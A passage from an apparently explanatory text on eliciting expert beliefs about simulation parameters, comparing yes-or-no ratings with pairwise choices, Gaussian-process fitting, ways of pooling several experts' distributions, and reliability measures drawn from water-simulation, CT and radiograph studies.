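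Another remedy is to use the same random numbers for both simulations in a pair, as in the phoropter method. This can fail when early events in a simulation affect later ones. If one simulated voter joins a different party and later voters tend to follow, the two charts may soon have little in common despite the shared numbers. The analyst should also use new random numbers for each pair, so that one unusual set does not affect the whole session.

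### Liquid simulations with and without a real video

Experts may judge more consistently if they can see a real example. *Perceptual Evaluation of Liquid Simulation Methods* (Um, Hu and Thuerey, 2017) tested this with online participants, who chose between two videos of simulated water. In one scene, a column of water collapsed into a tank and hit an obstacle. In the other, water sloshed in a rocking tank. Each study had six videos, made with two simulation methods at three levels of detail, and 50 people compared every pair.

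In some studies, participants also saw a video of the real experiment and picked the simulation closer to it. In others, there was no real video and they picked the one they preferred. Um and colleagues then changed one feature at a time and measured the correlation between the six scores before and after:

| What changed between the two studies | With a real video | Without a real video |
|---|---|---|
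| Opaque or transparent water | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| Collapsing column or rocking tank | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Two other simulation methods of the same types | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The real video made the largest difference when the look of the water changed. Without it, the scores for opaque water were uncorrelated with those for transparent water, although the underlying simulations were the same. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six videos. A rough 95% interval is −0.82 to 0.81 for the −0.01, and 0.77 to almost 1 for the 0.97 above it. The interval for the 0.84 is 0.09 to 0.98, so the apparent benefit when the scene changed could be chance.

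The two kinds of study also asked different questions. Participants who had no real video to compare against chose the simulation they preferred, and someone may prefer a video because the light on the water looks nice, without thinking it more realistic. The experiment therefore does not show how consistent their answers would have been if they had been asked to choose the more realistic simulation.

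### When a reference changes the question

Um and colleagues suggest that transparent water gave participants a different mental image when they had no reference to compare it with. A reference gives everyone the same image, which is useful for ranking simulation methods. But in prior elicitation, the analyst wants to learn about the expert's mental image.

Suppose an expert believes that a coin is fair, and the analyst shows a real run with 57 heads next to each pair. An expert who picks the output closer to the reference will favour results near 57 heads, and the belief distribution will peak near q = 0.57. The expert has then judged how well each output matches that run instead of whether it is realistic. The analyst could have estimated 0.57 from the real run without an expert. If the analyst later uses the same run as data in the Bayesian update, it counts twice.

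Asking the expert to match simulations to one case is the right task if the simulation has to reproduce a particular flood or election. For judging general realism, several varied examples are safer than one, and the expert can look at them before the session instead of alongside every question. For the voter simulation, the examples could be charts from different neighbourhoods that are not used in the later analysis.

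The reference can apparently show a different scene from the simulation, as long as the process is similar. When Um and colleagues replaced the video of the collapsing column with one of waves at a seashore, the new scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. When they used the rocking tank instead, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. This evidence comes from only one similar and one dissimilar reference.

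### Judging numerical accuracy by eye

*Spot the Difference* (Um, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used the same format to measure how accurate simulations were. Participants saw two still images and picked the one closer to a reference. The reference was a frame of the real experiment for the collapsing column and a simulated image in the other cases. The researchers knew the correct order because they had varied one setting in steps, such as the level of detail or the amount of added noise. The group's scores gave the correct order in all eight tests, although most participants probably knew nothing about the physics.

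Standard measures of error did not consistently improve as one method's simulation of the collapsing column became more detailed. Its error in water height rose from 0.091 to 0.108 at one measuring point and fell from 0.042 to 0.020 at another, and its scores on two standard measures of image similarity got slightly worse.

In a test that closely resembles a search for θ, Um and colleagues varied the angle of an aircraft wing and used the image at zero degrees as the reference. The scores rose as the angle approached zero from either side, so the participants' choices were enough to recover the reference angle. This is good evidence that people can see the visual effects of a parameter they don't understand. But the participants could see the reference image, whereas an expert in an elicitation has to rely on memory. The rankings also combined the answers of 50 people, and a single expert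 would have more trouble with the closest images.

### Order, sides and hidden checks

If the set of outputs is fixed in advance, the analyst can shuffle the questions to guard against order effects. This is harder in an adaptive session, because each question depends on the previous answers. The outputs usually become more realistic as the search proceeds, and an expert who gets used to good outputs may start to reject ones they would have accepted earlier. The analyst can check for this by repeating a few outputs from the initial grid throughout the session.

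In a choice task, the favourite may appear in pair after pair, and the expert may start to recognise it. Simulating a new output from the same θ for each pair makes this less likely. Randomising the side on which the favourite appears also matters more here, because an expert who leans towards one side would otherwise keep choosing the favourite or keep rejecting it.

Asking experts the same question twice shows how consistent their answers are. Um and colleagues asked about every pair twice in both studies, with the sides chosen at random. In the first set of tests in *Spot the Difference*, 83% of the repeated answers matched. When the researchers cut one set of images into quarters, 86% of the answers matched for the lower left quarter. Only 52% matched for the two upper quarters, where there was little to see, which is about what guessing would produce. Swapping the sides for every repeat,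 instead of choosing them at random, would also expose an expert who always clicks on the left, because none of that expert's answers would match.

In the 2017 studies, Um and colleagues rejected participants whose answers to repeated pairs matched less than 70% of the time, but rejecting them made little difference to the results. With 15 repeated pairs, someone clicking at random would pass this test about 6% of the time. The same limit would be unfair in an adaptive session full of close pairs, because an expert who prefers A to B in 80% of showings gives matching answers only 68% of the time, even when paying full attention.

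With a single expert, the analyst can make about one question in ten a hidden repeat, asked at least ten questions after the original. Repeats should use the same outputs, because a new run could change the answer even if the expert's judgement has not changed. A few easy pairs, such as 52 heads against 95 for an expert who has said that the coin is roughly fair, help the analyst distinguish inattention from difficulty. These pairs should not count toward the number of questions allotted to the adaptive rule, since their answers add almost no information about θ.

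## Turning the answers into a distribution over the parameter

After the session, the analyst has the expert's answers for a limited set of parameter values, or pairs of values. A Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every value of θ, including the many that the expert never judged. PRECIOUS, the procedure of Thomas and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process classifier to fill these gaps in both formats.

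### Fitting a curve to yes-or-no ratings

A classifier learns from examples how probable each answer is under different conditions. In a rating task the answer is yes or no, and the only condition that varies is θ. PRECIOUS assumes that a hidden curve f(θ) governs the answers:

P(yes | θ) = Φ(f(θ))

This is the earlier rating formula with f(θ) in place of (u(θ) − c)/σ, so f is the number of standard deviations by which the score of a typical output at θ exceeds the expert's threshold. The analyst doesn't need to know the score, the threshold or the noise separately.

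The Gaussian process adds the assumption that f is smooth. A common version sets the correlation between f at two parameter values to

exp(−(θ − θ′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is a length that the analyst chooses or the computer estimates. With ℓ = 0.1, values 0.05 apart have a correlation of 0.88 and values 0.3 apart have one of 0.01. A yes at q = 0.50 therefore raises the estimate at 0.55 almost as much, but says next to nothing about 0.80. If ℓ is too long, the fit smooths away a narrow peak. If it is too short, single answers produce bumps of their own.

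Yes-or-no answers make the exact calculation intractable, so Thomas and colleagues use an approximation called expectation propagation. It gives a bell curve for f at each θ, with a mean m and a standard deviation v. The predicted chance of a yes is then

P(yes | θ) = Φ(m / √(1 + v²))

If m is 2 and the analyst is sure of it, the predicted chance is 98%. If m is 2 but v is also 2, the chance falls to 81%, because the true f might be much lower. Before there are any answers, m is usually set to zero everywhere for lack of better knowledge, as *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping* (2023) notes, so the predicted chance is 50%.

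The last step is Bayes' theorem. The analyst starts from a distribution p(θ), often flat, and computes

p(θ | yes) = P(yes | θ) × p(θ) / P(yes)

where P(yes) is the average of P(yes | θ) over the starting distribution. Suppose that a coin can have only five biases, each with a starting probability of 20%. The automated expert accepts 99.8% of outputs from the fair coin, 87.0% from coins with q = 0.4 or 0.6, and 16.3% from coins with q = 0.3 or 0.7. The average is 61%, so the fair coin gets 0.2 × 0.998 / 0.61, or 33%. The next two get 28% each, and the outer two get 5% each.

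The result depends on the starting distribution, and even a flat one is not fully neutral, because whether it is flat depends on how the parameter is expressed. Suppose the ratings provide no information about a parameter between 0 and 1. Its mean stays at 0.5 if the starting distribution is flat over the parameter, but is 0.67 if the distribution is flat over the parameter's square.

The same approach works for ratings on a scale. *Active Learning of Fractional-Order Viscoelastic Model Parameters for Realistic Haptic Rendering* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to ratings of how realistic a simulated material feels, given as "different", "similar" or "close". The model still has a hidden curve f, but two boundaries now divide its noisy values into the three grades. If f is 0.5, the boundaries are at −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities are 7% for "different",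 62% for "similar" and 31% for "close". To get a belief distribution from such a fit, the analyst has to decide which grades count as realistic. Counting only the top grade usually gives a narrower distribution from the same answers.

### When no parameter value looks realistic

Thomas and colleagues propose the average P(yes) as a measure of misspecification. The higher it is, the more often the simulation produces outputs the expert finds realistic. The analyst should compute it from the fitted curve, because an adaptive rule shows more outputs from promising parameter values, which makes the raw share of yes answers misleading.

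A low average can also come from the analyst's starting range rather than a flaw in the simulation. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely too. The automated expert accepts 31 of these 101 results, so P(yes) is only 31%, although the simulation is a perfect model of a coin. With the same simulation and expert, a starting range of 0.4 to 0.6 would give 97%.

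A low peak in the fitted curve is a better warning of a bad simulation than a low average. In the coin example, the peak is 99.8% whichever range the analyst starts from. An expert who accepted 31% of outputs at every value of θ would produce the same average as the coin expert but a peak of only 31%, which would be a reason to doubt the simulation. Strict experts also lower the peak, so the analyst still needs to mix a few real outputs with the simulated ones to tell a strict expert from a bad simulation.

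Choices provide no such warning, since the expert always has to pick one of the two outputs. *TrafficRLHF*, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023), restores it with an extra option. Annotators watched several simulated traffic scenes with the same starting conditions and either picked the most realistic or answered that none looked realistic. How often they answer "none" depends on how many scenes they see. If an annotator would accept one scene in ten, independently of the others, "none" is the answer for 59% of sets of five and 35% of sets of ten. An analyst who uses these answers as a warning has to account for the size of the set, or a larger set will make the simulation look better than it is.

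### Reading choices as ratios of belief

For choices, PRECIOUS trains a classifier on two parameter values at once. The hidden curve is the sum of one part that depends on θ₁ and another that depends on θ₂:

P(θ₁ chosen over θ₂) = Φ(g(θ₁) + h(θ₂))

As in the exact coin calculation, Thomas and colleagues then treat the odds of choosing one value over another as the ratio of the beliefs in those two values. They compare every value with the most believable one, which makes the calculation more stable. Rescaling these odds to a total of 1 gives the distribution. With the five coins, the fair coin gets 75%, its two neighbours 12% each, and the outer two 0.3% each. The rating version gave the fair coin only 33%. Unlike the rating version, this calculation contains no starting distribution, so an analyst with a reason to favour some values from the outset has to multiply one in separately.

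The chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A must add up to 100%, which holds for all pairs only if h is the negative of g. An analyst can enforce this condition by fitting Φ(g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)), which is Thurstone's formula.

The choice of reference value also affects the result. Under Thurstone's formula, comparing two distant values directly gives more extreme odds than multiplying the odds for the steps between them, so using the best value as the reference makes the tails thinner than comparing neighbouring values would.

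### The coin test

Thomas and colleagues first ran both versions on the automated coin expert, with 100 answers in each format and a flat starting distribution. Both curves peaked at q = 0.5, consistent with the earlier exact calculation, and became sharper as answers accumulated.

The rating curve also rose slightly at its far ends. The expert had judged few outputs there, and far from any answers the classifier's estimate moves back towards its starting value of 50%. As a result, a coin that nearly always lands heads looks more believable than it should. Thomas and colleagues suggest using a starting distribution that declines towards the ends. Asking for a few ratings there would also help.

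The curve sharpens for a similar reason. With few answers, the analyst knows little about the expert, so v is large, all the predictions lie closer to 50%, and the curve is broad. More answers remove this extra width, leaving the curve that the expert's rule implies. Thomas and colleagues show the two kinds of uncertainty separately by drawing a band around each curve, from its 10% to its 90% quantile. The analyst has reason to ask more questions if the band is wide, but not if only the curve is.

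Mikkola and colleagues, in their review of prior elicitation, propose a different reading of such answers. The analyst assumes that the expert has one value of θ in mind, specifies how an expert with that value would answer each question, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer the value. The resulting distribution represents the analyst's uncertainty about the expert's opinion, so it narrows towards a single value as answers accumulate. This would be correct for the automated expert, who is certain that the coin is fair, but it would overstate the certainty of a human expert who is unsure, unless the analyst also modelled that expert's doubt.

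The width of the distribution matters less when more data follow. In the exact calculation, the standard deviation was 0.10 for ratings and 0.057 for choices. Centred on 0.5, distributions of these widths carry about as much weight as 24 and 76 earlier tosses. If a real coin then lands heads 60 times in 100, the updated estimate of q is 0.581 using ratings and 0.557 using choices. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the estimates are 0.598 and 0.593, so the question format hardly matters.

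The coin test shows that the software can recover a known rule. The test is easy because the automated expert's answers are always consistent and never become stricter, and because the simulation can reproduce the true process.

### Norwegian and American voters

For the second test, Thomas and colleagues recruited five Norwegians to judge charts of party support among 100 voters, once with Norway in mind and once with the United States. Each participant rated 50 charts and judged 50 pairs. The starting distribution for the dispersion parameter α was flat.

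The expected answer was a higher α for Norway than for the United States, because seven parties had each won more than 4% of the vote in Norway's latest election, while only two candidates had done so in the latest American presidential election.

The absolute values of α are hard to interpret, so the results are best read as a comparison between the two countries. Thomas and colleagues call their simulation a Dirichlet process. In the textbook version, voters arrive one at a time, and after n voters the next one founds a new party with probability α/(α + n). Otherwise the voter joins an existing party, with larger parties more likely to attract them. With α = 0.5, 100 voters would form about three parties on average. The published example for α = 0.5 has fifteen, so α is probably on a different scale in their simulation.

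Thomas and colleagues combined the five participants' distributions in two ways. They averaged them at each value of α, and they multiplied them together and rescaled the product. The table gives the mean of each combined distribution, with its standard deviation in brackets:

| Format | How combined | United States | Norway | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Averaged | 0.399 (0.262) | 0.464 (0.252) | 0.065 |
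| Ratings | Multiplied | 0.243 (0.089) | 0.387 (0.121) | 0.144 |
| Choices | Averaged | 0.291 (0.207) | 0.419 (0.196) | 0.128 |
| Choices | Multiplied | 0.208 (0.092) | 0.421 (0.085) | 0.213 |

Norway is higher in all four comparisons. The difference is smallest for averaged ratings, probably because the sceptical participants rejected nearly every chart. Bayes' theorem divides by the average chance of a yes, so only the relative height of the curve matters. A participant who accepts 4% of charts at every α and one who accepts 96% both end up with a flat distribution. A sceptic's curve could in principle have a clear peak, since belief would triple if the chance of a yes rose from 2% to 6%, but such a change is hard to detect from 50 ratings with only two or three yeses.

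A flat distribution has a mean of 0.5, so including one in an average pulls the average towards 0.5. If three participants have means of 0.30 for the United States and 0.42 for Norway, and two sceptics have flat distributions for both, the averages across all five are 0.38 and 0.45. The difference between the countries shrinks from 0.12 to 0.07. These figures are invented, but they are close to the results from the ratings.

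Multiplying by a flat distribution changes nothing, so the sceptics don't affect the product. With multiplication, the means from the two formats differ by only about 0.035 for each country, compared with 0.108 for the United States and 0.045 for Norway with averaging. This supports the view that the ratings and choices gave different results more because of flat curves than because of any real difference in opinion.

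The sceptics may have meant that the simulation is no good, and neither rule preserves that message. Each participant's average probability of answering yes would record it. Thomas and colleagues recommend this figure as a diagnostic but do not report it for the voter study, where it would have been most interesting.

### Averaging or multiplying the experts' distributions

The two rules give very different results when experts disagree. Suppose two experts' distributions are bell curves centered on 0.2 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average has two humps and a standard deviation of 0.22, while the product has a single peak at 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Yet each expert considers 0.4 only about a seventh as believable as their own best guess.

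The product also gets narrower when experts agree. Multiplying five identical bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.207 gives one with a standard deviation of 0.093, because the width is divided by √5. In the voter study, averaging the American choices gave a standard deviation of 0.207, and multiplying them gave 0.092. The product's apparent precision is therefore about what multiplication would produce for any five people with similar, vague views.

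Whether this narrowing is justified depends on where the experts got their opinions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that multiplication suits experts with private information, because each one then adds something new. For experts who rely on shared information, they favour the geometric average, which takes the n-th root of the product of n distributions before rescaling. Five identical distributions then stay as they are. The five Norwegians had presumably followed the same elections in much the same news, so the geometric average seems the better choice. (If the starting distribution isn't flat, plain multiplication also counts it once per expert, and the analyst has to divide out the extra copies.)

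Dietrich and List defend ordinary averaging as a fair procedure that gives every expert a say, but not as the best way to use the experts' evidence. One symptom is that the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after updating on new data, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains. Suppose one expert gives an 80% probability that a coin is fair and another gives 20%, and both take the alternative to be a coin with q = 0.7. New tosses then turn out to be four times as likely under the biased coin as under the fair one. Averaging first and then updating gives a 20% probability that the coin is fair, while updating each expert's probability first and then averaging gives 28%. The geometric average gives 20% in either order.

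The geometric average can change a probability that the experts agree on. For example, two experts both give θ = 0.7 a probability of 50%. One gives 40% to θ = 0.2 and 10% to θ = 0.3, and the other gives 10% to θ = 0.2 and 40% to θ = 0.3. The geometric average raises the probability of θ = 0.7 to 56%, while the ordinary average leaves it at 50%.

The rules also treat low probabilities differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that the geometric average, also called logarithmic pooling, gives more weight to very low probabilities than ordinary averaging does, and that it typically performs better on real forecasts. People state their own probabilities in those forecasts, but in PRECIOUS a probability near zero may come from the classifier's behaviour in a region with few answers. It would still pull the pooled probability close to zero, almost regardless of the other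 experts. Before multiplying, the analyst should check how many answers support the tails of each expert's distribution.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single rule for combining opinions suits every purpose. One option they survey is to keep the disagreement, so that experts who say 20% and 40% jointly hold a range from 20% to 40%. With simulations, the analyst can do something similar by running the later analysis once with each expert's distribution and reporting the spread of the conclusions. If the conclusions agree, the choice of rule for combining the distributions doesn't matter.

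### How far the voter study goes

With only five people, guessing would produce a unanimous ranking of Norway above the United States one time in 32, so even that result would be weak evidence. The four rows of the table are not independent confirmations, because the same five people supplied all the answers. They were also lay judges, and as Norwegians they knew Norway firsthand but the United States mostly indirectly.

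The right value of α is also unknown, so the study can test the order of the two countries but not the accuracy of either estimate. Fitting α to real results from many neighbourhoods would have provided a benchmark, but comparing the estimates with it would have tested the participants' knowledge of politics as well as the method. The coin test has a known answer but no human expert. Training people on an invented country, as in the pilot described earlier, would have provided both a known answer and human experts.

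Thomas and colleagues did not repeat questions or time the answers, so their study can't show which format gave steadier answers or took less work. Choices produced sharper curves, but these need not be more accurate, as the example of the coin tossed 1,000 times shows.

### Several parameters at once

Many simulations have more than one unknown parameter, and the expert's beliefs about them may be linked. An expert might believe that a disease spreads through frequent contacts with a low risk of infection or rare contacts with a high risk, but not through frequent contacts with a high risk. The belief distribution then has a diagonal or curved shape, which separate questions about each parameter would miss.

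Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, whose 2025 paper supplied the formula linking odds to beliefs, developed a method for such cases. It starts from the density of the winning points, which is how often the chosen point falls in each part of the parameter space. Experts choose believable points more often, so this density has the same peaks as the belief distribution. It is flatter, though, because an unlikely point still wins when the other point is even less likely.

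For example, suppose an expert gives three parameter values probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The analyst draws both members of each pair at random, and the expert chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise level of 1. The three values then make up 45%, 35% and 20% of the winners.

To undo the flattening, the analyst can raise the winning shares to a power and rescale them, which is called tempering. A power of 2.2 turns the shares into 57%, 33% and 9%, close to the true beliefs. No single power is exactly right. Recovering the ratio between the top two values takes a power of 2.8, and between the bottom two a power of 1.9. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami prove that an exact correction exists if the power may vary from place to place. In terms of slopes, with p_w for the density of the winning points, it is

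slope of log p(θ) = τ(θ) × slope of log p_w(θ)

Both slopes point in the same direction, and the positive number τ(θ) says how much steeper the belief distribution is at that point. They derive formulas for τ under Bradley–Terry noise and one other type. Their method has four steps:

1. **Choices.** The analyst draws pairs of points from a known distribution, and the expert picks the more believable point of each pair.
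2. **Winners.** A diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, learns the density of the winners. It trains on winners and losers together, since the losers show where winners are rare.
3. **Correction.** A second network estimates how believable any point is relative to any other. From these ratios and the noise level, the computer calculates τ(θ).
4. **Samples.** The computer draws points from the belief distribution with a random walk that follows the corrected slopes uphill.

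The analyst has to know the distribution in the first step because winners also concentrate where the analyst asks most often. Uniformly drawn pairs avoid this problem, and for other known distributions the method transforms the parameter space so that the draws become uniform. If an adaptive rule chose the pairs, the analyst would also have to estimate how often the rule sampled each part of the space.

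### How many choices it takes

All the tests used simulated experts or a language model. For most of them, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami collected 1,000 choices per parameter. They measured the error as Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move, on average, to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. For a crescent-shaped belief distribution in a square six units wide, the error was 0.37, compared with 1.37 for their earlier method using the same choices. With 16 parameters, the error fell only from 5.50 to 5.00.

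At 20 seconds each, the 2,000 choices for two parameters would take a human expert 11 hours, and the 16,000 choices for 16 parameters would take 89 hours. The paper shows a good result for two parameters from only 200 choices, which would take a little over an hour. But according to the paper, the method may be unreliable with fewer than about 100 choices per parameter unless someone tunes its settings carefully. Two parameters are therefore about the limit for a single session.

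The earlier method, from *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024), could also use rankings of several points. With 100 questions about a crescent-shaped distribution, the error was 0.70 when the simulated expert compared two points, 0.39 when it ranked three and 0.17 when it ranked five. Ranking five points settles the order of ten pairs, so each answer gives much more information, but a person also needs longer to give it. The comparison doesn't account for that extra time or for fatigue, since the experts were simulated.

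For a less artificial test, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami used the language model Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, as the expert on housing in California. They took 220 choices from its earlier rankings of imaginary districts with eight features, such as income and house age. The resulting distribution had a mean house age of 27.6 years, close to the 28.6 in real data, but a mean district population of 2,998, compared with 1,425 in real data. The model may have overestimated populations, or the method may have inferred the distribution poorly from its answers, since 220 choices is far below the recommended minimum for eight features. The model's actual beliefs are unknown, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

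### When the assumed noise is wrong

The correction τ(θ) depends on the expert's noise, which the method takes as known. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami checked how much a wrong assumption hurts. The method always assumed Bradley–Terry noise at a level of 0.78, while the simulated expert's true level ranged from 0.1 to 5. These are the average errors over ten runs for three belief distributions, each with two parameters:

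| True noise level | One crescent | Two crescents | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.78 (as assumed) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the expert's Bradley–Terry noise with Thurstone's bell-curve noise also had little effect. The worst result for the single crescent, 0.69, came from a third type of noise at its highest level. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami conclude that the method is relatively robust.

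That is reassuring about where the estimated distribution lies, but less so about its width. In theory, assuming 0.78 when the truth is 0.1 should shrink a bell-shaped belief distribution to about a third of its proper width, and assuming 0.78 when the truth is 5 should stretch it to two and a half times its proper width. The first mistake adds little to the Wasserstein distance. If a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 units came out at a third of its proper width, the error would be only about 0.1, small next to the 0.37 that the method gets when its assumption is right. The settings that keep the networks from overfitting may also determine part of the width. According to the paper, the overall scale and the tails are hard to estimate from choices.

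Collecting more choices or repeating the same pairs won't determine the noise level, because choices don't fix the unit of the scale. Fixing the unit requires a different kind of question.

For a single parameter, one direct question can be enough to set the noise level. Suppose that the choices give a bell curve around q = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.057, assuming a noise level of 1. The analyst asks how likely it is that q lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the expert says 50%. A bell curve with half its area in that range has a standard deviation of 0.074, so the noise level must be about 0.59. Raising the fitted curve to the power of 0.59 gives it the right width. The expert's 50% may be overconfident, like other direct answers about probabilities. But the expert gives only one such answer, and the choices still determine the position and shape of the curve.

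## Checking whether the answers are consistent

Thomas and colleagues asked each question only once, so the evidence on how consistent experts are comes mostly from other people who judge by eye, such as radiologists and hydrologists. An expert's answers can be consistent in one sense and not in another:

| Property | How to test ratings | How to test choices |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: one expert gives the same answer again | Show the same output twice | Show the same pair twice, with the sides swapped |
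| Agreement: different experts give the same answer | Show every expert the same outputs | Show every expert the same pairs |
| Transitivity: the answers fit a single order | No test, because grades always form an order | Ask about all three pairs among three outputs and look for circles |
| Accuracy: the answers are right | Use a process whose parameter the analyst knows | Use pairs from such a process |

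Judgements can have the other three properties and still be inaccurate. Suppose each output shows the full sequence of 100 tosses, and the expert believes that a real coin hardly ever lands heads five times in a row. They will reject any sequence with such a run every time, never contradict themselves, and agree with colleagues who share the belief. But a fair coin produces such a run in about 81% of sequences. Shah and colleagues could measure accuracy because distances between cities have right answers, but most judgements of realism can only be checked for the other three.

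### What an intraclass correlation measures

Many studies measure repeatability and agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* defines it as

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between the items and σ_w² is the variance between different answers about the same item. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation comes from real differences between the items.

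The result therefore depends on which outputs the analyst shows. On the coin scale, an expert with a noise of 5 points has an ICC of 0.80 if the outputs' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.26 if the standard deviation is 3 points, even though the expert is equally careful in both cases. An ICC from a varied set of outputs will be too high for a later session in which an adaptive rule shows only plausible ones.

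Averaging the ratings of k judges also raises the ICC, because the formula then uses σ_w²/k instead of σ_w². *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* reports an ICC of 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of four, calculated from the same scores. If only one expert will take part in an elicitation, the single-judge ICC is the relevant figure.

The ICC can be low even when an expert's grades are almost perfectly repeatable. Suppose an expert grades 25 outputs twice and gives 23 of them a 4 both times. Of the other two, one goes from 3 to 4 and the other from 4 to 3. The grades match for 92% of the outputs, but the ICC is about −0.04 because the outputs' average grades hardly differ. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an ICC of −0.123 for a model that both raters had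 scored near the maximum, and the ICC was low for the same reason.

The choice of ICC also depends on whether differences in strictness should count as disagreement. If one expert always grades exactly one point lower than another, an ICC for consistency ignores the gap and equals 1. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the gap, and is about 0.67 if each expert's grades have a standard deviation of one point. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, since a higher figure for consistency reveals a systematic difference between experts.

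For yes-or-no answers, a common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of matching answers for chance:

κ = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

An expert who accepts 90% of outputs at random will match their own earlier answers 82% of the time. If an expert's answers match 90% of the time, κ is only 0.44.

### Six observers and two sets of CT scans

Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, compared the two formats on abdominal CT scans from 25 patients. They used software to add the noise that a lower radiation dose would have caused, and made two sets of 50 scans, each containing the 25 originals. The other 25 scans varied widely in quality in one set and only slightly in the other.

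Five radiologists and one trainee judged both sets, at least two weeks apart. They graded each scan from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They also chose the better of two scans until a sorting algorithm could rank all 50, which took about 220 choices. The table shows the ICC for agreement between observers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Set of scans | Five-point scale | Choices |
|---|---|---|
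| High variation | 0.665 (0.396–0.814) | 0.785 (0.676–0.867) |
| Low variation | 0.276 (0.034–0.500) | 0.562 (0.337–0.729) |

These figures describe the average of all six observers. For a single observer, the equivalent increase is from about 0.25 to 0.38 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.18 in the second. So even when observers chose between two simulations, one observer's answers predicted the others' poorly.

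Repeatability comes from the 25 original scans, which every observer judged in both sessions. These ICCs are for one observer at a time:

| Observer | Five-point scale | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.610 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.267 | 0.826 |
| 6 | 0.588 | 0.705 |

Four observers were more repeatable when choosing than when rating, one was about the same, and observer 4 was much less repeatable. Average repeatability was 0.32 for rating and 0.53 for choosing. With only 25 scans, the individual figures are very uncertain, and the two 95% intervals overlap for every observer except observer 5.

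Observer 5 gave nearly all of the repeated scans a 4 but ranked them in a similar order both times, so this observer could see differences that the five grades were too coarse to record. Across all observers, more than 90% of the scans had a median grade of 3 or 4, so in practice the scale had little more than two points.

### Is the CT comparison fair?

Both pairs of intervals for agreement overlap, but this doesn't show that the formats are equally good, because the same people judged the same scans in both and some of the uncertainty is shared. A better test, which Hoeijmakers and colleagues don't report, would resample the scans many times and calculate the difference between the two ICCs each time.

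The two formats also used very different amounts of evidence. Each observer graded each scan once but compared it with other scans almost nine times on average. The comparisons took about three times as long as the grades in total, although a single comparison took only about two thirds as long as a single grade.

As a rough estimate from the single-observer figures, a study using the scale would need about 11 observers for the high-variation set and 20 for the low-variation set to match the agreement that six observers reached by choosing. Six people choosing take as much time as 18 people grading. By this estimate, grading would have taken less time to reach the same reliability for the high-variation set, and choosing would have taken slightly less for the low-variation set.

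A ranking also cannot show that one observer is stricter than another, because everyone who ranks 50 scans uses the numbers 1 to 50 once each and so has the same average rank. On the scale, observer 1 mostly gave lower grades than observer 2, and Hoeijmakers and colleagues used the ICC for absolute agreement, which counts that difference as disagreement. Some of the improvement in agreement therefore comes from turning answers into ranks, and might have appeared if the researchers had converted the grades to ranks too.

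The repeatability figures may understate how repeatable the choices were, because the original scans appeared alongside different images in the two sessions. This can change a scan's rank even if the observer's opinion of it stays the same.

### Ranking the ratings

In *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, Phelps, Naeger and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when researchers rank the ratings too. They digitally blurred one normal chest radiograph to make ten images of different sharpness. Readers judged the images in pairs and on a ten-point scale, and the researchers compared the results with the true sharpness using Lin's concordance correlation. This equals 1 only if the two sets of numbers are identical, so it is lower for readers who put the images in the right order but use the wrong part of the scale.

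| Method | Concordance with true sharpness |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 1.0 |
| Ratings turned into ranks | 0.99 |
| Raw ratings | 0.83 |
| Raw ratings, second attempt | 0.87 |
| Raw ratings, with reference images | 0.91 |

Converting the ratings to ranks removed almost all of the gap. A reader who avoids the ends of the scale and uses only half its range gets a concordance of 0.8 even if they order the images perfectly, and converting to ranks raises this to 1. But the images differed in only one obvious way, so the order was easy to get right in either format. Choices could still have an advantage for outputs that are harder to tell apart.

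Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012) ran a harder test with photographs, reported in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*. They used ten photographs, each with three levels of compression and three levels of artificial sharpening. Seventeen people rated the images on five-point scales, and a separate group of 11 compared them in pairs. Everyone did each task three times, on different days. Before comparing the formats, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to have the same average and spread, so that differences in strictness would not count against the ratings.

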